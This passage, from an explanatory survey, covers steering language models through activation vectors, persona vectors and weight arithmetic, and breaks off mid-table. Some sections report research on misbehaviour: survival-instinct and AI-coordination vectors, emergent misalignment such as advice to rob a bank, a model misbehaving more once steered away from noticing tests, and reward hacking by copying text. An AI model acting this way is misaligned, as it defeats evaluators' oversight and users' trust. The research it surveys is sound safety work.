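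The effect on toxicity was smaller. Activation addition lowered OPT-6.7B's average toxicity from 0.134 to 0.112 but raised its perplexity from 8.9 to 13.8. Turner's team compared the 0.112 with 0.122 for the best version of Pei and colleagues' prompt subtraction. But they took the 0.122 from the earlier paper, where unsteered OPT scored 0.152 rather than 0.134. Relative to these starting points, prompt subtraction reduced toxicity by 20% and activation addition by 16%.

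A single pair of prompts gives a noisy vector, and the user still has to search for prompts, a layer and a coefficient that work. Panickssery and colleagues reduced the noise with contrastive activation addition, which averages over many multiple-choice questions. They recorded activations at the answer letter, rescaled the vectors for different behaviours to the same length, and added them at every token after the user's prompt. They tested seven behaviours, including corrigibility (willingness to let people change the model) and myopic reward (a preference for smaller but earlier rewards), on the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 Chat.

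Steering worked best at layer 13 in the 7B model and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13B model. The table gives the average probability, over 50 new questions, that the 13B model assigned to the answer showing each behaviour, with steering at layer 13. For the last two columns, the model was also given a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation) asking for the behaviour.

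| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added | System prompt only | System prompt and vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Corrigibility | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Myopic reward | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
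| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

For six of the seven behaviours, adding the vector increased the behaviour and subtracting it reduced the behaviour. Sycophancy fell slightly in both cases. Using the system prompt and adding the vector together strengthened five of the seven. Subtracting the vector while prompting for the opposite behaviour lowered six, and refusal fell the most, from 0.74 to 0.41.

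Panickssery and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate the 7B model's written answers on a ten-point scale. On this measure, sycophancy did change, rising from 0.58 to 1.26 when they added the vector and falling to 0.26 when they subtracted it. In one example, a user proposes eating only dessert, and the model calls this a great idea with the vector added at a coefficient of 2 but recommends a balanced diet with it subtracted. Scores for myopic reward ranged more widely, from 0.20 to 4.38. But refusal stayed at about 4.6 throughout, and coordination with other AIs rose whether they added or subtracted its vector. Larger coefficients damaged the text.

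The researchers then fine-tuned the 7B model on the same multiple-choice questions and steered the fine-tuned models. For corrigibility, hallucination and myopic reward, adding steering shifted the written answers further in both directions than fine-tuning alone. For example, it raised the myopic reward score from 3.50 to 6.16 in the model tuned toward that behaviour. Fine-tuning toward sycophancy did not carry over to written answers. It lowered their score from 0.58 to 0, whereas a vector made from the same kind of questions had raised it. The researchers did not optimise the fine-tuning settings, so the comparison probably favours steering.

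Panickssery and colleagues tested whether steering damaged general knowledge, using a two-option version of MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects. The unsteered 13B model gave the correct option an average probability of 0.63, and the steered versions gave it between 0.57 and 0.65. The researchers consider the effect minimal. But guessing would give 0.50, so subtracting the hallucination vector, the worst case, removed almost half of the model's margin over chance.

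### Persona vectors

Contrastive activation addition still requires a suitable set of questions for each trait. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues automated this preparation and called the resulting vectors *persona vectors*. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Shifting the Gradient*. The developer describes a trait, and a language model answers questions likely to bring it out, first when prompted to show the trait and then when prompted to show its opposite. A judge model discards responses that don't fit. The developer then runs the target model on the remaining text, averages its activations over every token of the responses, and subtracts the opposite-trait average from the trait average, which gives one vector per layer.

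Chen's team focused on the traits "evil", sycophancy and hallucination, and Grant and colleagues studied others, such as optimism, pirate speech and writing in capitals. A judge model measures a trait by scoring ten answers to each of 20 open-ended questions on a scale of 0 to 100. It rates the answers' coherence separately.

In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) subtracted the sycophancy and hallucination vectors from three ordinary chat models, two Qwen2.5 and one Llama 3.1. The traits started between 4% and 34% and fell below 6% in every case. Coherence stayed above 89%, except when they subtracted the hallucination vector from the Llama model and it fell to 40%. This was a fairly easy test because the models had not been trained to show either trait.

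Chen and Arditi (2025) ran a harder test in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 facts from after its original training data ended, each rephrased as 20 questions and answers. Accuracy on the facts rose from about 6% to 93%, but the model also made things up more often. Subtracting the hallucination vector with a coefficient of 2 returned the hallucination score to its original level of about 20, but it also cut accuracy on the new facts to 37% and substantially lowered the MMLU score.

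Chen and Arditi had predicted the rise in hallucination. New facts and invented ones both lie outside the original training data, so training a model to state new facts can make it generally more likely to state uncertain things. This may also explain the loss of accuracy, since subtracting that tendency would suppress the new facts along with the invented ones.

### Adding the unwanted trait during training

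Chen and Arditi got a better result by adding the hallucination vector while the model learned the facts, then removing it before the model was used. With a coefficient of 1.25, this *preventative steering* reduced hallucination to the same level, kept 79% accuracy on the new facts and did not lower the MMLU score.

The sign reverses because training compensates for whatever the developer adds. Suppose fitting the training examples requires an activation of 3 along the trait direction, and the model currently produces 1. Ordinary training changes the weights to raise this to 3, so the model ends up with the trait. If the developer adds 2 during training, the weights don't need to raise the activation, and the model still produces 1 after the developer removes the vector. If the developer adds 4, training lowers the model's own activation to −1. Subtracting 2 would leave the trait stronger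 than ordinary training does, because the weights would have to produce 5.

Grant and colleagues tested this account by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on answers that recommend cruelty and manipulation. Without the added vector, the model's "evil" score reached 91.7. Adding the vector during training reduced the final score to 63.3 with a coefficient of 1, 33.3 with 2 and 2.8 with 9. A random vector of the same length as the one with coefficient 2 left 98% of the trait in place, so the reduction depends on the vector's direction.

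They also measured which way training pushed the activations. At the start, the examples pushed them toward "evil", and adding the vector with a coefficient of 2 reversed the push. After training, the protected model's own activations were further from "evil" than the original model's, which is consistent with overshooting. The vector made the training examples harder to predict at the strengths that protected best. The protection keeps improving after the vector has overshot, so filling the gap is only part of the explanation.

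Overshooting also explains how preventative steering can remove a trait a model already has. When Grant and colleagues continued training an "evil" model on the same data, its evil score ended 61 points lower with the vector than without it. Chen and Arditi applied preventative steering during training on correct medical answers, which don't encourage hallucination or sycophancy. Both traits fell from their ordinary levels to about zero, with a negligible effect on MMLU.

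The push along one direction is only part of the mechanism, however. When Grant and colleagues deleted that part of the training signal without adding a vector, the model's trait score still reached 89.6 after one pass through the data, compared with 90.0 normally, so training can evidently produce the trait through other directions too. The protection also varied by trait. For a model trained on hallucinated answers, the vector reduced the score only from 99.3 to 86.0. Chen and Arditi got their better result using different data and steering every layer, while Grant and colleagues steered one.

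Preventative steering can also block harmless learning. Grant and colleagues wrote all the "evil" answers in capitals to see whether a model trained with steering would still learn to use capitals. Without steering, 99.4% of the model's letters were capitals, compared with 50.8% at a steering coefficient of 2. Stronger steering stopped the "evil" almost completely but also blocked the capitals.

Developers can also use a prompt instead of the vector. In *inoculation prompting*, they prompt the model to show the unwanted trait during training, then remove the prompt afterwards. This gave a final score of 31.6, about as much protection as the vector at a coefficient of 2, but it lowered the trait by only 0.7 points in the already "evil" model.

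Tang and colleagues found that preventative steering can also change how often a model complies with harmful requests. They trained models on examples of hallucination while adding the hallucination vector, then tested them on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. With a coefficient of 3, the 7B Qwen model complied with 4.4% of the requests, compared with 72.3% without the vector, although hallucination remained at 77.3%. Much of this drop in compliance may offset damage from the training examples, which alone seem to have weakened the model's refusals.

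The sycophancy vector had mixed side effects on safety. On Llama, harmful requests succeeded 11.9% of the time with the vector and 8.2% without it, but results on a different safety test improved slightly. MMLU and coherence hardly changed in any of these experiments, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the effects on safety. Each result comes from a single training run, so the small differences for sycophancy are less certain than the large ones for hallucination.

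### Values in the psychological sense

Most of these experiments concern faults or styles. *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead uses psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values: achievement, stimulation, hedonism, self-direction, power, security, tradition, conformity, benevolence and universalism. Its method, ConVA, changes how the developer finds a vector and how much of it the software adds.

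The researchers first asked GPT-4o for sentences for and against each value. For security, the sentences in favour often mentioned "digital" and "financial" matters, while those against rarely did, so a vector would have captured these subjects along with the value. The two sides shared only three of their 25 most frequent words. The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite each positive sentence to express the opposite value in the same situation and with similar grammar. This raised the number of shared words to 17 and gave 100 closely matched pairs per value.

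Instead of averaging differences, ConVA trains a simple classifier on the activations. For an activation *e*, the classifier estimates the probability that the text expresses the value as sigmoid(w·e + b), where the sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. The steering vector is *w* scaled to length 1. To raise the estimate to a chosen probability P₀, the software needs a coefficient of

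ε = ( log(P₀/(1 − P₀)) − w·e − b ) / ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of *w*. For example, if w·e + b = −1, ‖w‖ = 2 and P₀ = 0.9, then ε = (2.2 + 1)/2 = 1.6. If the estimate is already above P₀, the software adds nothing. This addresses the problem of pushing every activation equally, because the coefficient depends on how much of the value is already there. ConVA repeats the calculation at many layers, skipping the last five, where steering tended to make the text less fluent.

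A separate classifier, used as a gate, allows steering only when the user's question involves the value. On four MMLU subjects, which test general ability, Llama 2 7B Chat scored 0.476 without steering, 0.272 with ungated ConVA and 0.455 with the gate. MMLU questions normally have four options, so ungated steering brought the model close to the 0.25 expected from guessing. The gate limits the damage to questions that pass through it, but doesn't make steering less harmful on those questions.

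For each value, Jin and colleagues wrote 100 dilemmas with GPT-4o, such as whether to spend a bonus on a luxurious holiday or save it for a child's education. GPT-4o then judged whether the model's answer gave priority to the value. ConVA had the highest success rate on all ten values, with an average relative improvement of 29.6%, and at least 97% of its answers were fluent. Power was harder to move than the other values, both with ConVA and with the other methods tested. On a 14B Qwen model, using only 80% of the data pairs lowered the success rates for power and achievement by about 13% to 40%, but made no difference for hedonism or stimulation.

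Three human raters found a larger advantage for ConVA, judging that it succeeded in 79% to 87% of cases, compared with 47% to 52% for contrastive activation addition and 30% to 43% for prompting the model to play someone who holds the value. ConVA also worked when the prompt told the model to play someone who rejects the value.

The unsteered model often answers a dilemma with a list of pros and cons, which counts as failing to prioritise the target value, so some of the improvement may come from making the model more decisive. The vectors also don't always match Schwartz's theory of human values, which treats security and self-direction as opposed. In Llama 2 their vectors pointed in similar directions, so steering toward one could also steer somewhat toward the other.

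### Reports from AI developers

Companies that build large models have mainly described steering as a tool for research and testing. OpenAI used it to investigate why GPT-4o became broadly malicious after fine-tuning on bad advice in a single field. One version, trained on incorrect car-maintenance advice, suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, each with its own direction.

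Out of 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning. They then added each feature's direction to the original model's activations and kept the ten that most strongly produced malicious answers. They named the most effective one the "toxic persona". Adding it made ordinary GPT-4o malicious, and subtracting it suppressed the malice in the fine-tuned versions. Both times, they used the strongest coefficient that left at most 10% of answers incoherent.

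*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) applied a similar search to open models, where 20% of the candidate features caused misalignment. One feature in Google's Gemma 3 27B raised the rate of misaligned answers to 62%, compared with at most 35% from fine-tuning. The size of the change in a feature's activity did not predict how well the feature would steer the model, so researchers have to test each candidate.

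At Google DeepMind, Kurzeja and a colleague tried to make Gemini 1.5 more truthful using vectors that they trained rather than computed by averaging. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, rose by more than 10%, and the models mostly kept their other abilities. After an update to Gemini 1.5, prompting did at least as well, and the team ended the project. That result agrees with a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in which prompting beat every steering method they tested on two Gemma 2 models.

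Anthropic has used steering to check whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release with features related to evaluations and with contrasting statements that a scenario was real or fictional. The model then mentioned less often that it might be in a test, and in some cases it misbehaved more.

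## Adding and subtracting fine-tuned weights

A developer has to add a steering vector every time the model runs, but only has to edit the weights once. Ilharco and colleagues edit the weights by adding λτ, where the task vector τ is the change that fine-tuning made to them. They choose the scaling factor λ by trying several values on held-out examples. The arithmetic works weight by weight, so all the models must have the same architecture. In these experiments, the models also started from the same pretrained weights.

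### Negation, addition and analogy

To test negation, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on highly toxic online comments and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. They then scored 1,000 samples of the edited model's text with a toxicity classifier and measured its perplexity on Wikipedia articles.

| Model | Toxic outputs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
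| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Toxic task vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Trained to predict toxic comments badly | 0.0% | over 10 billion |
| Random vector of the same size added | 4.8% | 16.4 |

Subtraction removed more toxicity than training on harmless comments did, and it reduced fluency less. The random vector had no effect, so the direction of the change matters, not just its size. Training the model to get worse at predicting toxic comments made it unusable, probably because its predictions can always get worse. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights little once the model fits the examples, which keeps the task vector fairly short.

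To test addition, the researchers fine-tuned copies of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on eight tasks such as reading digits and recognising cars. Adding the task vectors for two tasks gave a single model that kept, on average across all pairs, 98.9% of the accuracy of the two separately fine-tuned models. The best model with all eight vectors kept 91.2%. The gains were smaller when they tried to improve one language task with vectors from other tasks. For each of four tasks, they searched 427 public models for the most helpful vector, and the average score rose from 78.1 to 78.6.

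The third operation is analogy. If A is to B as C is to D, then C plus B minus A should approximate the task vector for D. Suppose a developer wants to classify the sentiment of Yelp reviews but has labels only for Amazon reviews. They can take the vector for Amazon sentiment, add one for predicting Yelp text and subtract one for predicting Amazon text. With a small language model, this raised accuracy on Yelp from 88.6% to 89.9%, compared with 91.1% for training on labelled Yelp reviews. With a large model it added only 0.1 points. An analogy between photographs and sketches improved image classification by 3.4 points on average, about as much as labelling 100 more images.

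### Weight disentanglement

Ilharco and colleagues noticed that vectors for different tasks were nearly orthogonal, and suggested that this keeps them from interfering with each other. Similar tasks, such as two kinds of digit recognition, had more similar vectors. But orthogonal changes to the weights can still interact in later layers. In *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) therefore defined a condition on the model's outputs instead.

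Let f(x; θ) be the output for input x, and let D₁ to Dₙ be the sets of inputs that belong to each task, with no overlaps. A model with starting weights θ₀ has *weight disentanglement* if, over the range of coefficients in use,

f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + … + αₙτₙ) = f(x; θ₀ + αᵢτᵢ) when x is in Dᵢ

and the output stays at f(x; θ₀) when x belongs to none of the tasks. In other words, each vector changes the outputs only for its own inputs. This doesn't guarantee that the model performs any of the tasks well, only that the other edits leave its performance alone.

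The researchers measured interference by counting how often predictions changed when they added a second task's vector. They found little interference near CLIP's starting weights, but more once the coefficients exceeded 1.

One earlier explanation was that fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the network behaves almost linearly:

f(x; θ₀ + τ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + τ · ∇f(x; θ₀)

Here ∇f is the rate at which the output changes with each weight. If this linear approximation were exact, adding two task vectors would add their effects on the logits, as the methods that sum predictions do. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested the idea by putting ordinary task vectors into the approximation and by training new ones within it. The table gives averages over the eight tasks for their smallest CLIP model. For subtraction, they required the model to keep about 95% of its accuracy on ImageNet, a general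 image test.

| Method | Accuracy, all eight vectors added | Share of specialists' accuracy kept | Accuracy on a task after subtracting its vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.4% | – | 48.4% |
| Ordinary model and vectors | 71.4% | 76.5% | 24.0% |
| Linear approximation, ordinary vectors | 57.1% | 81.9% | 14.8% |
| Linear approximation, vectors trained for it | 76.5% | 85.4% | 10.9% |

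The fall from 71.4% to 57.1% shows that ordinary fine-tuning relies on nonlinear effects, so the earlier explanation is incomplete. But the linear models kept more of their specialists' accuracy, which is consistent with less interference. Training within the approximation recovered most of the lost ability and kept the separation. The advantage over ordinary task vectors shrank to 3.4 points in the largest model, where those vectors already interfered less.

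Disentanglement requires more than linearity. Linearity makes the vectors' effects add up, but the digit vector must also have almost no effect on a picture of a car. Pretraining seems to produce this separation. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest network from random weights, its accuracy averaged 48.5% on the individual tasks, but adding the eight vectors gave 5.5%, about the same as an untrained network. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) notes that the way a developer constructs the task vectors can also produce separation.

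The definition fits values less well than it fits image tasks. Pictures of cars and pictures of digits are separate inputs, but a single question can call for both honesty and kindness. Disentanglement could explain how a model keeps its habit of refusing dangerous requests while it learns to write code, but it doesn't specify what should happen when two values apply to the same reply.

### Related and conflicting tasks

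Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, allow tasks to be related. They study a one-layer transformer, a much simplified language model, that sorts token sequences into two classes. Each task has a pattern μ, and the correct class depends on whether μ or its opposite, −μ, occurs more often in the sequence. They use the dot product α = μ₁ · μ₂ to measure how two tasks are related, from 1 for identical to −1 for opposite, and ask which values of λ make θ₀ + τ₁ + λτ₂ succeed.

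| Relation | To perform both tasks | To perform the first but not the second |
|---|---|---|
| Related (α > 0) | λ of about 1 − α or more | Possible only if α is not too close to 1, with λ at zero or slightly above |
| Unrelated (α = 0) | λ of about 1 or more | λ of zero or less |
| Conflicting (α < 0) | No λ works | A negative λ, down to a limit of order −1/α² |

When two tasks are related, the first task's vector already helps with the second task, so a smaller λ is enough. For the same reason, it is hard to make a model good at one task but not the other. A large λ can also cause errors, because the possible error on the first task grows in proportion to the size of λ. The starting model in the proof can do neither task, so the last column includes cases where the model never learns the second.

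Li and colleagues checked the pattern on a standard image classifier, which had to tell odd digits from even ones when the digits were coloured red or green. In the related tasks, odd digits tended to be red in both datasets. In the conflicting tasks, they tended to be red in the first dataset and green in the second. In the unrelated tasks, colour was informative in only one dataset.

| Relation | Aim | Best λ | First task | Second task |
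|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related | Perform both | 0.2 | 95.6% | 92.5% |
| Related | Forget the second | 0 | 95.2% | 90.5% |
| Unrelated | Perform both | 1.4 | 91.8% | 88.4% |
| Unrelated | Forget the second | −0.6 | 95.0% | 50.3% |
| Conflicting | Perform both | 0.6 | 79.5% | 62.5% |
| Conflicting | Forget the second | −1.0 | 94.2% | 5.0% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the model forgot the second task when the tasks were unrelated. But to score only 5% on the conflicting task, it must still be using the colours, with the opposite meaning.

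The theory also covers new tasks whose patterns partly overlap with old ones, which helps explain why analogies can work. In another digit experiment, a model made by adding 1.2 times one vector and subtracting 0.6 times another scored 91.7% on a third dataset. The two fine-tuned models scored 88.1% and 45.1% on that dataset, and a model trained on it directly scored 92.2%.

Subtracting a task vector for one text can also reduce a model's ability to reproduce others. Li and colleagues trained Phi-1.5, a small language model from Microsoft, on the first two Harry Potter books and *Pride and Prejudice*. They then subtracted a task vector for the first Harry Potter book. The overlap between the model's output and the original text fell by 37% for that book, 35% for its sequel and 15% for *Pride and Prejudice*. If flattery and warmth are similarly related in a model's weights, subtracting flattery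 would probably make the model colder.

### Averaging models trained on different rewards

Developers can make a task vector for a value by training a model on a reward. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, train one model per reward from a shared starting model, then average the weights:

θ = λ₁θ₁ + … + λₙθₙ

The λs are nonnegative and sum to 1, so this is the starting model plus a weighted average of the task vectors. The developer can choose the λs after training by trying different mixtures on sample prompts. The usual alternative is to train a new model for each weighted sum of the rewards.

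The method depends on two hypotheses. The first is that a mixture of models scores at least as high on each reward as the weighted average of those models' scores, using the same weights as the mixture. For example, if two models score 2 and 6 for helpfulness, the model halfway between them should score at least 4. The second is that the mixtures include the best available trade-offs, meaning no other model could improve on them in one reward without scoring lower on another.

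Rame and colleagues tested both hypotheses on LLaMA-7B, using one reward model that judged whether a summary was complete and another that judged whether it was factual. Mixtures of the two tuned models did better than the first hypothesis requires and roughly matched models trained directly on weighted sums of the rewards. The researchers compared the methods by measuring the area between each one's trade-off curve and an ideal point, where smaller is better. The mixtures scored 0.367 against 0.340 for direct training on news summaries, and 1.176 against 1.186 on summaries of Reddit posts. These results support the second hypothesis only relative to one training procedure because, as Rame and colleagues point out, the best possible trade-offs are unknown.

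Shi and colleagues, who add the models' predictions instead, prove that the second hypothesis can fail. For the KL penalty and most of its common alternatives, there are networks and rewards for which no average of the weights gives the best compromise. For example, suppose a network has two weights, u and v, which both start at zero, and it gives responses A, B and C logits of u, u² + v and 0. Suppose also that β = 1, the first reward gives A, B and C values of −1, 1 and 0, and the second gives them 1, 1 and 0.

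| Model | u | v | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Tuned for the first reward | −1 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.665 | 0.245 |
| Tuned for the second reward | 1 | 0 | 0.422 | 0.422 | 0.155 |
| Average of the tuned weights | 0 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Optimum for the average reward | 0 | 1 | 0.212 | 0.576 | 0.212 |

Both rewards favour B over C, but averaging the weights gives back the starting model and loses that preference. No other mixture of the weights reaches the optimum either, because v is zero in all of them. Averaging the two models' log-probabilities gives the optimum exactly.

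The theorem shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are in real language models or how much they reduce reward. In the example, the error comes from the u² term, which shrinks quickly near the starting weights. If the tuned models had u at −0.1 and 0.1, the averaged logit for B would be off by 0.01 instead of 1. Averaging can therefore work well for models that training has changed only slightly, and Rame and colleagues prove their hypotheses approximately for a simplified version of that case. If training changes only a final linear layer, averaging weights is the same as averaging logits, so the guarantee for predictions applies.

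Shi and colleagues warn that even when the best compromise is among the mixtures, the right λs may differ from the importance the developer assigns to each reward. A developer who wants to weight honesty at 70% can't assume that a λ of 0.7 will achieve this, and should test several mixtures.

Averaging two models' weights can also fail even when the models behave identically. The attention layers of a language model multiply two matrices together, so reversing the sign of both leaves the result unchanged, but averaging the original matrices with the reversed ones gives zeros. A shared starting point makes such a mismatch unlikely, which is one reason all these methods depend on it.

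### Contrastive weight steering

A single task vector for a trait also reflects the subject matter, format and length of the training answers. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, a paper from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, uses a second fine-tune to cancel these shared changes:

1. Have a model answer simple questions under a system prompt that asks for the trait, then under one that asks for the opposite.
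2. Remove the system prompts and fine-tune one copy of the model on each set of answers.
3. Subtract the weights of the second copy from those of the first.
4. Add a multiple of this difference to the original model, or to another model fine-tuned from it. To reduce the trait, subtract it.

This applies the expert and anti-expert rule to weights. The researchers mostly compared it with persona vectors, the averaged activation differences described earlier. They trained on a narrow set of questions and tested on quite different ones, because people may be able to judge a future model's behaviour only in situations much simpler than those it will face in use.

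Activation steering had a surprisingly weak effect on sycophancy in these less familiar tests. It mostly changed the tone of answers, while weight steering was better at changing their content. The difference matters because a model can stop complimenting users and still agree with their mistakes. In a related test, the researchers trained a model on greatest common divisor problems in which the user always suggested the right answer, then tested it with users who were always wrong. Weight steering again did more to reduce the resulting sycophancy.

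They also steered models toward "evil" and gave them multiple-choice questions about whether to act ethically. When the models had to answer immediately, activation steering generalized less well to these questions than weight steering did. When the models could reason first, the results depended heavily on the exact format. With activation steering, models also more often chose a different option from the one their reasoning supported.

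The refusal test began with a model trained never to refuse grade-school mathematics questions, which can weaken its refusals in general. The researchers tried to restore these refusals using a narrow set of extremely harmful requests, then tested the model on harmful questions phrased like school mathematics problems. Weight steering restored the refusals, while activation steering with the same data did not. Mixing the refusal examples into the mathematics training also worked surprisingly well. The conference abstract for *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* describes the repair of such side effects as partial and the gains from the original training as preserved.

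The difference may arise because the push from a weight edit depends on the input, unlike the push from a steering vector. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the effects are roughly linear. The CLIP experiments suggest that this is only an approximation.

The comparison was limited to simple tasks and mainly tested one form of activation steering, persona vectors, although the paper's appendix includes a version that steers every layer. The researchers didn't try preventative steering, and they checked for side effects only with narrow multiple-choice tests. They also did little to optimise weight steering, so it may perform better with more tuning. In an informal replication, a reader of their summary tried to make a small model put less emphasis on authority without changing its emphasis on avoiding harm to others. Weight steering scored higher than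 a carefully written prompt but lower than eight methods that work on activations, so its advantage over persona vectors may not extend to activation steering in general.

### Detecting a trait from the weights

A weight direction can also help developers inspect a model. The contrastive weight steering paper tried to detect *emergent misalignment*, the broad misbehaviour that OpenAI studied in GPT-4o, by computing an "evil" direction and measuring its cosine similarity to the change in weights from fine-tuning. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for orthogonal ones. With a few odd exceptions, the similarity distinguished models trained on data that causes emergent misalignment from models trained on control data.

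The check could reveal a problem that ordinary tests miss, because nobody has to find a prompt that makes the model misbehave. But the researchers say it gives a single, possibly unreliable number, and they doubt that a developer could do much with that number alone. The direction comes from misbehaviour that people can recognise, and subtler kinds may change the weights differently. The check would also fail if training hadn't pushed the model toward a harmful character but the model reasoned its way to harmful behaviour while answering.

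### Effects on different groups

An edit that improves a model's average score can still make it worse for some people. Gomezjurado Gonzalez, Naganuma and colleagues (2025), in *On Fairness of Task Arithmetic*, studied this in hate speech detection with Llama 2 7B. They fine-tuned a separate copy on comments associated with each gender or racial group, added all the task vectors with a single coefficient, and compared the result with ordinary fine-tuning on all groups' data. Their measures included the gaps between groups in how often the model flagged comments and in its error rates.

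Adding task vectors improved results or left them about the same for some groups and lowered them slightly for others, so it did not consistently make the model less fair. Changing the coefficient could narrow the gaps between groups while keeping accuracy competitive, as could adding the task vector of a poorly served group to the ordinary fine-tuned model. The evidence is weaker for small groups, since the data contained 2,057 comments associated with women but only 114 with non-binary people.

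*FairMerging* (ICML 2026), however, reports that merging models can widen the gaps between groups even when average accuracy holds up. Its theoretical limit on the added gap depends on how far merging moves the weights and how unevenly the groups' errors respond. It proposes first making the model less sensitive to changes in its weights, then choosing the coefficients with fairness as an explicit aim.

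## How much to add, and what subtraction leaves behind

Developers usually choose a coefficient by trying several values and keeping the one that works best. For a model tuned with a KL penalty, though, the number has an exact meaning: multiplying the model's log-ratio to its reference by λ has the same effect as retraining it with the penalty divided by λ. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, turned this result into a way of adjusting a finished model. (They are a different team from the one that devised the expert and anti-expert rule.)

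### Changing the penalty after training

As before, ideal training with a penalty of β produces

P_β(y) = P₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

Dividing by P₀ and raising both sides to the power λ gives

(P_β(y) / P₀(y))^λ = exp(λR(y)/β) / Z^λ

Now multiply by P₀(y) and rescale. Z^λ is the same for every response, so it cancels, leaving a distribution proportional to

P₀(y) · exp( R(y) / (β/λ) )

This is the optimum for a penalty of β/λ, and nobody needs the reward function to compute it. Here is the result for the earlier honesty example, where A is kind but dishonest, B is honest but unkind, and C is both honest and kind:

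| λ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.731 | 0.161 | 0.108 |
| 0 (reference model) | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| 0.5 | 0.378 | 0.373 | 0.249 |
| 1 (tuned model) | 0.269 | 0.439 | 0.292 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.528 | 0.352 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.596 | 0.397 |

Values of λ between 0 and 1 blend the two models, and values above 1 push the model further towards honesty than training did. Whatever the value of λ, B remains 1.5 times as likely as C, even though C is kinder, because B and C are equally honest and the reference model favours B.

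In practice the software applies the formula one token at a time, as softmax(λz_tuned + (1 − λ)z_reference), which only approximates applying it to whole responses. Running two models also doubles the time and memory. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest using the method to try many values of λ without retraining for each, then retraining once at the best one. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) instead trains a single model to reproduce the mixture.

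### Going beyond the trained strength

A large λ multiplies the errors in a reward along with the rest of it. Suppose a faulty reward scores copying the user's text 0.5 higher than a good answer, β is 1, and the reference model makes the copy only 1% as likely as the good answer. At λ = 1 the copy is 1.6% as likely. At λ = 5 this rises to 12%, and at λ = 10 the copy is more likely than the good answer. Retraining with a tenth of the penalty would have the same problem, since the fault is in the reward.

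Liu and colleagues demonstrated this with a deliberately crude reward, training a small model to write summaries of 40 to 50 tokens with no reward for quality. As λ increased, both the adjusted model and models retrained at each penalty hit the target length more often, but a judge model rated their summaries worse. A model can earn such a reward by copying the source and cutting it off at the right length.

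With better rewards, the best λ depended on the model:

- **Summaries of Reddit posts.** The researchers tried λ from 0.5 to 10 on a model trained with a reward learned from human preferences. Some values above 1 produced better summaries than the tuned model, and retraining confirmed the gain. The judge's ratings of adjusted and retrained models generally agreed even above 1, although a different measure of accuracy showed a widening gap. When the researchers trained a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected summaries, the best λ was below 1.
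- **Rewriting arguments without inventing any.** In the published example, the model added claims of its own at λ = 0.011 and rewrote the arguments faithfully at λ = 2. At λ = 5 it copied them word for word and added scraps of code.
- **General chat.** For Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, scores on a conversation benchmark were about as high as they got at λ = 1, and nearly as high at 0.5.

Preference training had cut Zephyr's score on grade-school mathematics from 36.5% to 12.7%. The chat result led Liu and colleagues to retrain it at the penalty corresponding to the lower setting, λ = 0.5, and the score recovered to 30.0%. Its conversation score fell only from 7.37 to 7.23 out of 10. A developer looking only at conversation scores would have had no reason to prefer the weaker setting.

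Developers can extrapolate weights too. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, start from a model's weights before preference training, θ₀, and after it, θ₁, and compute

θ₁ + α(θ₁ − θ₀)

Multiplying the task vector by 1 + α, where α is small, moves the model a little further in the direction training took it. If training was still improving the model when it stopped, this should improve it more. In a test on twelve public models, α was set between 0.1 and 0.5 for each, using a reward model that had played no part in training them. Win rates against GPT-4, adjusted for the judge's bias toward long answers, rose by 0.3 to 4.5 percentage points for all twelve. One model gained 10.1 points without the adjustment and 2.4 with it, so much of its raw gain probably came from longer answers.

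To see when extrapolation helps, Zheng and colleagues trained the same starting model on different amounts of preference data:

| Share of data used | Adjusted win rate, tuned model | After extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
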